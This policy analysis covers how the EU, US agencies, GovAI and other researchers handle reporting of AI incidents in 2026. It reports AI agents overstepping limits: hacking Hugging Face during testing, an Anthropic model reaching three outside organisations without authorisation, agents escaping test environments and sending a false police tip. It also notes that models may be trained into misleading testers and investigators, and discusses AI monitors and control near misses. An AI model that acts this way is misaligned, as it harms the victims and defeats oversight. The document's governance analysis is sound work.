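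This argument is more promising than stretching the definition of real-world testing. A provider's duty to manage systemic risk would mean little if it did not cover damage that a model under test does outside the laboratory. If the Commission loses this argument, though, it will have no power over the kind of incident that caused most of the alarm in 2026.

### The AI Office's requests and their status

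By 9 October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests concern the Hugging Face hack and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

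Uuk lists what the Commission wants to know:

- how many incidents there were
- where they affected the EU
- how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggest.

The question about numbers is probably the most useful, because OpenAI had told the AI Office about one hack, and the office could not tell from that whether it was a rare accident or the worst of several thousand.

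Strictly, the Commission hasn't opened an investigation, though some news stories call this one. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) does so, and also notes that lawyers contest the Act's reach. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc, that was still the position on 6 December.

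The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, which would be €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation. An open letter that Uuk summarises asks EU leaders to go further if necessary, by testing the companies' models and even removing them from the market.

### The US federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It recommends ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The guidance uses "SI" as short for "super intelligence", the government's term for AI.

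Under the guidance, an SI control incident happens when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break the limits its operator has set. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and can define the task or protect human oversight. The actions count as a control incident even if they affect nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it read.

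A control incident is different from a cybersecurity incident, in which someone threatens or compromises a computer system or its information. An agent that hacks a company causes both. Anthropic's visa applications look like a control incident, as Hoefer points out, even though the State Department said the episode never compromised its systems. The false police tip seems to be one too, since the guidance gives unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example.

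A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. For example, an agent might find a way out of its test environment, but an engineer shuts it down before it can escape. No law discussed so far clearly requires a company to report such an event, but the guidance recommends that companies learn from it and provides a channel for telling the government.

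The definition of a control incident is broad, but the word "significant" leaves companies a lot of discretion. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, the company could reasonably say that fetching public information was not significant. The agencies ask each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave a common scale for future work. The NSA's announcement of the guidance says these incidents involve actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance also includes actions that never affect anyone outside the company. A company that read only the announcement might leave out internal cases, which are often the earliest warning.

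According to Hoefer, the guidance asks companies to:

- preserve the evidence
- keep logs that are hard to tamper with
- reconstruct what the agents did
- find the root cause
- write a report on the incident and the response
- strengthen controls before the agents resume work.

These records matter most when accounts differ, as they do over RubyGems. They would also help a company check its own monitors. Chris Painter, president of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch agents under test, because people can't read that much data. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. The agencies also want companies to work with independent auditors and to involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project.

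The guidance treats telling the victims, telling the government and telling the public as three separate practices. In several of the 2026 cases the victim was a public body, so one message could have informed both the victim and the government. In the Gemini case, telling the three companies would still have left the government and the public uninformed.

All ten practices are voluntary, although the agencies' advice may come to influence what courts consider reasonable care. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It lists further work on collecting evidence, sharing information and deciding which duties belong to developers, deployers and users. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents.

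### The task force's reporting process

The White House used stronger language in October, when its new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. According to Hoefer, the task force held its first formal meeting in the middle of that month and assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

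Hoefer notes that the task force is examining a wider range of events than the three agencies are. It includes jailbreaks, in which a person tricks a model into ignoring its rules, while the agencies focus on agents that cross a boundary without being told to. The distinction is worth keeping in any report form because better filters may stop a jailbreak but won't help much with an agent that nobody was trying to mislead.

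It isn't clear what would happen to a company that ignored the task force. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report an escape. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, but the accord is only a promise. Until Congress passes a law, "must" probably means that a company that hides an incident will anger the government. That may be enough to get companies that want federal contracts to report.

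### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published its proposals on 18 September, before the federal guidance. In its brief, Zaheed Kara observes that the public learned of the incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the AI companies' own disclosures, not through mandatory reporting.

| GovAI's recommendation | What it could change |
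|---|---|
| Include near misses | A company would report an agent that found a way out of a test, even if it harmed nobody |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Lawyers would no longer need to argue about whether a test is exempt |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases | Investigators would not need the company's permission, as METR did at OpenAI |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | A victim could find out whom to contact |
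| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators could check disputed accounts such as OpenAI's of RubyGems |
| Try out safe harbours | A company would risk less by reporting early and frankly |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Other developers could close the same gap |

The second recommendation would do the most to prevent a repeat of the arguments over Hugging Face, because any rule that depends on a product being on the market will be hard to apply to a laboratory accident. The third and seventh address a weakness in the EU's rules, which GovAI says do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons across the industry. OpenAI did publish a technical report and let METR investigate, but GovAI considers such investigations too limited to answer important questions.

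Near misses are harder to handle. If companies reported a total of 10,000 a year and each took an official an hour to read, the work would occupy about six full-time staff. A national government could afford that, but a state office with a small staff would struggle. A sensible compromise would be for companies to report serious near misses individually and provide regular counts of the rest, in a common format. The counts would help a regulator notice if escapes were becoming more frequent.

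### Whether candid reports would feed lawsuits

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew, but Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. The legal risk is already real, since Bot Mutiny's list of events involving OpenAI's agents includes a lawsuit connected with Hugging Face. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to report late and say as little as possible.

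Current rules only partly protect companies that report incidents. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes, but a regulator can still act on the facts in the report. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, though a court could order a company to hand over its own copy.

GovAI proposes trials of safe harbours, which are rules that shield a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. American aviation has used one for decades. If pilots report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

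An AI version would need similar limits. It could bar regulators and plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence while letting them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Hugging Face could still sue for the cost of repairing its systems. Protecting the company from liability for the hack itself seems hard to justify, because the victim would have to bear that cost to encourage the company to report candidly.

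The protection should also require prompt reporting, so a company that waited a month to disclose a finding, as OpenAI did with Medicare, shouldn't get it. On those terms a pilot seems worth trying. Companies now mostly choose for themselves what to reveal, so plaintiffs don't have a steady supply of candid reports to lose.

### Reporting beyond frontier companies

GovAI and the state laws focus on the companies that train the most capable models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, by Matias and Zhang (2026), argues that this leaves out much of the danger. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. Developers had also released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, many for finance and business.

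Matias and Zhang object to laws, such as New York's RAISE Act, that base the duty to report on the computing power used to train a model. A modest model with access to a company's bank account may do more damage than a powerful one that can only answer questions. They propose looking instead at how independently an agent acts, where it works and which tools it can use.

Incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can also go unreported. Suppose an accountancy firm runs an agent on such a model, and the agent files false tax returns for 200 clients. The model's developer would have no way of seeing this. The firm or the tax office might notice, but New York's law would not require either of them to report it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover everyone in the chain from developer to deployer.

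They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead the people who test them or investigate incidents, and that researchers don't yet have a reliable way to prevent this. Investigators therefore can't depend on an agent's own explanation of what it did. Matias and Zhang want common standards for reporting and analyzing incidents, rules on investigators' conflicts of interest, and an easy way to file reports.

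The case for including deployers is convincing, but applying the rules for frontier developers to them would be a mistake. A ten-person accountancy firm can't run a root cause analysis of a neural network, but it can keep the logs and fill in a short form saying what its agent did, which model it used and who was harmed. The authority could then combine reports from many firms and look for a common fault in the model, which none of them could find alone.

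## A test of reporting triggers on ten incidents

Months after the Hugging Face hack, lawyers were still arguing about whether EU law covered it. Legislators could find such gaps earlier by checking which past incidents a reporting rule would catch. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to ten incidents from 2024 to early 2026.

The paper tests the ten incidents against eight criteria of its own, based on AI laws and on older reporting rules in finance, public health and cybersecurity, rather than directly against the EU AI Act or SB 53. It then compares its criteria with the wording of those two laws.

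The criteria determine whether an incident needs an international response. "Escalate" means that countries have to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that other countries needn't respond, though a national regulator still might.

### The eight criteria

| Criterion | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help cause the incident? | If not, discard. If the evidence is unclear, keep the case and investigate |
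| 2. Scope | Does the law exclude this field, such as military use? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate danger | Has a model given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone stolen a dangerous model's weights, or is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop its system? | If so, escalate without waiting for harm |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? | If so, assess the group as a whole |
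| 5. Harm | Has harm in any of ten categories reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
| 6. Spread | Does the response need other countries? | If so, escalate, or in milder cases alert |
| 7. Permanence | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Did people narrowly avoid level 4 or 5 harm that could happen in other systems? | If so, alert. If not, discard |

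The time limit for the pattern criterion depends on the root cause. It is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, such as a flaw in one model, and 60 days for a similar setting or group of users. The limit is 90 days when different models behave in the same harmful way, because such a pattern takes longer to notice.

An assessor judges permanence by asking whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore it, and finally repair the damage to society. For example, a company might block a source of false data within hours but need months to retrain the models that learned from it, and never fully regain the public's trust.

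### The ten incidents

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Spread |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbots were linked to psychological harm in several countries | Escalate | Spread and permanence |
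| An AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed use of AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |
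| Russian military intelligence funded a campaign of AI-made fake news | Escalate | Severity as a group |
| A linked network of websites planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severity as a group |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role. They also gave a sensible result for Moltbook, where researchers needed less than three minutes to reach about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software log in to other services. Moltbook secured the database within hours, so the actual harm was level 2 or 3, but thieves could have raised it to 4 or 5.

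Gomez and colleagues also varied the facts of each case to see when the result would change. If AI had demonstrably helped the accused in India to produce ricin, the incident would have gone from "discard" to immediate escalation.

### Grok's images under the criteria

In January 2026, thousands of people used Grok on the social network X to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour, which would have been about 160,000 a day if that rate had held.

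1. Grok made the images, so AI was clearly a cause.
2. The system was a civilian product and therefore in scope.
3. None of the three immediate dangers applied.
4. The images shared a root cause, so the assessors treated them as a group.
5. The harm fell under toxic content, rights and privacy. Even as a group, the images reached only level 3.
6. Regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations, which was good evidence of harm in more than one country. The incident escalated here.
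7. Nobody can recall images that have spread online, which supported the same result.

The severity scale does not adjust for who is harmed. AI Forensics, a research group, found that nearly 10% of the content it recovered showed minors in sexual activities, but the score would have been the same if every victim had been an adult. Gomez and colleagues want assessors to raise the severity when an incident affects children or other vulnerable people.

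### Psychological harm under the criteria

Cause is much harder to establish for chatbots. Nobody can tell from one conversation whether a user would have become ill anyway, so Gomez and colleagues rated their confidence in AI's role as only medium. They suggest comparing rates instead. If people who have a certain kind of conversation come to harm more often than expected, that is better evidence than any single case.

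The incident posed no immediate danger, but it met the pattern criterion because different chatbots share tendencies such as flattering users. The assessors recorded the harm under physical harm and rights, since the scale has no category for psychological harm. It then qualified for escalation because it was still spreading, the products cross borders, and some of the reported harm, including deaths, was permanent.

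The evidence that harm had spread across countries was weaker than in the Grok case. The reported deaths and hospital stays came mostly from the United States, and OpenAI's estimate of users in distress had no breakdown by country. Gomez and colleagues inferred harm elsewhere from the chatbots' worldwide use.

They also misdescribe the estimate, because OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users doesn't count suicidal thoughts. The figure also doesn't measure how many of those users ChatGPT harmed.

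### Whether severity caused the escalations

Gomez and colleagues give conflicting accounts of these cases. They write that the severity criterion caught both once they had grouped the individual harms, but also that neither case reached level 4 in any category, the minimum for escalating on severity.

Scoring the images as a group doesn't resolve the conflict. A single image might score 2 or 3 and millions of images might score more, but in a longer companion paper the researchers give the whole group of Grok images a 3. They also attribute both escalations to spread across borders and call the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm. That explanation fits the Grok score, so the result can still be right even though the stated reason is wrong.

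The companion paper gives the chatbot case a 4 in its detailed results but a score below 4 in its discussion. The lower score seems more plausible because MIT's expert survey used a scale with the same five levels, on which level 3 covers up to 99 casualties, so a 4 for physical harm would need at least 100. Either score leads to escalation under the companion paper's rules, because the harm's spread and permanence are enough to trigger it.

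But the two papers have different rules. The shorter one requires both level 4 severity and spread across borders, so Grok's level 3 images would have led only to an alert. In the companion paper, confirmed harm in two countries is enough, however small it is. Under a literal reading, a chatbot that misquoted a €15 fee to one customer in Spain and another in Portugal would require an international response. If spread could trigger escalation only for harm at level 3 or above, the rule would exclude the misquoted fee but still cover Grok's images.

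### Four faults in existing rules

Gomez and colleagues find that the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed. A developer may discover that someone has stolen its model's weights but never learn how the thief used them, so it can't tell whether a rule that depends on injury requires a report. Gomez and colleagues would require a report without confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and permanent harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. The World Health Organization's rules already take this approach to smallpox, requiring a report of even a single case.

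SB 53 has one similar trigger, which applies when a model deceives its developer. For stolen weights, Gomez and colleagues quote the definition that the California Legislature wrote for whistleblowers, which is wider than the one for incident reports.

Another fault is judging incidents one by one. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the harm from a "single incident", and neither law has a procedure for combining small, related harms, although DORA has one for banks. Combining harms is a sound idea, but it needs limits. Almost any popular product will look dangerous if an assessor adds up enough minor complaints, and a root cause as broad as "chatbots flatter people" could cover a great many. A company can usually find only the technical faults in its own products, so a central body would have to look for patterns across companies.

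Some thresholds are also impossible to test in practice. To apply the fundamental rights part of the EU's threshold, a provider would have to list the relevant laws, work out what breaches each one and find signs of a breach in its own data. Gomez and colleagues put the threshold in California's SB 53, 50 casualties or $1 billion, in the same category because it would miss a data breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people. That seems to be a different problem, since California's threshold is fairly clear but too high. Agreeing on measurable signs in advance would help with the EU's threshold, which is low enough but unclear, but it wouldn't lower California's.

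The last fault is treating continuing harms as events. Psychological harm from chatbots, slow manipulation and the gradual loss of reliable information have no clear start or end. Gomez and colleagues admit that their own criteria have this fault. A harm that never stops spreading always meets the criterion on spread, so it would either stay escalated forever, which would be uninformative, or go unnoticed.

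### Reporting a change in the rate

Banks face a similar problem with fraud. Some customers lose money every day, so a bank compares its losses with a normal level and escalates when they exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies treat standing conditions the same way and report an abnormal change in how common, severe or widely distributed a harm is.

Suppose a chatbot company has 200 million weekly users, and 0.10% of them show signs of severe emotional dependence. The company must report if the rate exceeds 0.12% for two weeks in a row, or 0.15% in any single week. It then releases an update that makes the chatbot more affectionate.

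| Week | Rate | People | Report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.101% | 202,000 | No |
| First week after | 0.125% | 250,000 | Not yet |
| Second week after | 0.131% | 262,000 | Yes |

This gives a standing condition a start date, which it otherwise lacks. A 15-day deadline can run from the day the company gets the second high figure. The company doesn't have to identify a victim or prove that the update caused the rise, since an investigation can look into both later.

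The company needs a large sample. If it checks a million random users a week, it expects 1,000 cases, and chance will usually move that number by no more than about 60, so a count of 1,250 is clearly a real rise. If it checks only 10,000 users, it expects 10 cases, and chance could easily produce 12 or 13.

Children should have a separate tolerance. If a tenth of users are children and their rate doubles to 0.20% while the adults' rate stays at 0.10%, the overall rate rises only to 0.11%, which doesn't set off any reporting trigger.

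The strongest objection is that a baseline makes existing harm look acceptable. In this example, 200,000 people a week could keep showing signs of dependence without the company having to report it. A company that starts at 0.40% with the same 20% margin could let its rate rise to 0.48% before reporting, while a rival would have to report at a quarter of that rate. Adding a common ceiling for all companies to each company's own baseline would address much of this problem.

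The baseline also has to stay fixed, as in a trigger based on unemployment, because a moving average would rise along with a slow increase.

### What rate monitoring needs first

Companies first need shared definitions, because nobody can combine OpenAI's counts of users with Anthropic's counts of conversations. Bank regulators faced this problem with operational losses, and the international Basel II rules set out seven standard types of event. AI has no standard classification, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that this also makes it hard to compare how companies sort incidents when they first detect them.

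The data must also be continuous. OpenAI and Anthropic have published occasional studies, which can't show a sudden rise between studies. To monitor regularly, a company would have to decide how often to measure, whom to sample and which signs to count. When it improves its detector, it should run the old and new versions together for a while, or the additional cases the new one catches could look like a surge in harm.

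Some changes are visible only when companies pool their figures. Suppose ten companies each normally learn of four hospital admissions a month linked to their chatbots, and the number rises to six at each. Even without a real increase, a single company would see six or more in about one month in five. The combined total would rise from 40 to 60, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The companies could share these totals without sharing anyone's conversations. Gomez and colleagues suggest doing this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

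Pooling also has limits, because three of the four linked incidents in the Russian campaign left no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors found the links, so an incident office would need a way to hear from them as well.

Gomez and colleagues want definitions first, then monitoring, then tolerances. Following that order strictly could take years. Gomez and Machado accept in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that provisional definitions would be useful, even if imperfect. Starting with provisional definitions seems better, because a regulator can compare a company with its own past before the industry agrees on definitions, as long as the company keeps measuring the same thing in the same way.

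### How much ten incidents can prove

The sample is small, and Gomez and colleagues chose it to cover different kinds of risk, so the five escalations out of ten don't show how often real incidents would escalate. There are arguably only nine cases, since the propaganda network is part of the wider Russian campaign.

A bigger weakness is that the list contains almost no trivial incidents, so a rule that escalated everything would have made almost no errors. Adding ten minor cases, such as the misquoted fee, would have shown how many false alarms the criteria produce.

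The scoring also depends on judgement, and the researchers report no check of whether outsiders would reach the same results. Several results don't follow clearly from the written criteria:

- AI's role in the ricin plot was unknown. The criteria call for keeping such a case open while someone investigates, but the assessors discarded it.
- The companion paper excludes no fields from its scope, yet the assessors discarded the military case for being military. They estimated its severity at 5, the highest in the sample.
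- The near-miss criterion is for harm that people narrowly avoided, but the AI agent did publish its attack on the programmer.
- The Russian incidents stretched over about two years, and investigators linked some of them long after the 90-day limit. The assessors still grouped them.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and suggest repeating the exercise with policymakers, developers and the public. The four faults are better supported than the scores because they depend mainly on the wording of the laws, which anyone can check.

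### Reporting rules in twenty jurisdictions

The gaps extend beyond California and the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no developer of the most advanced models, including Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the UK. The EU was also one of the twenty. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

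If they completed a search and found no rule in one of these areas, they recorded a "confirmed absence". This is more useful than a blank, which could mean that nobody had looked. A confirmed absence doesn't prove that no rule exists, and a country's general safety laws might still cover an AI accident.

Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Incident reporting mostly relied on channels built for other purposes, so the duty to report usually fell on businesses that use AI. For example, a bank might have to report a failure to its financial supervisor, while the company that trained the faulty model had no duty to tell anyone.

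Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps as the ten-incident study: no way to combine small related incidents, no duty to report near misses, and no faster route for irreversible harm. This confirmation is weaker than it appears because Schwab co-wrote both studies and Gomez helped design the system for classifying the survey's data. The survey also left near misses out of its definition of incident reporting, so a country that required reports only of near misses would have counted as having no reporting rule.

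Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of these gaps without waiting for an international agreement. That is probably true of a duty to report deaths or stolen model weights. A small country acting alone would find it harder to monitor rates, because the data belong to foreign companies that it can't license or tax. It could still require companies that sell AI services to its government to provide national figures, and several countries could ask for the same figures in the same format.
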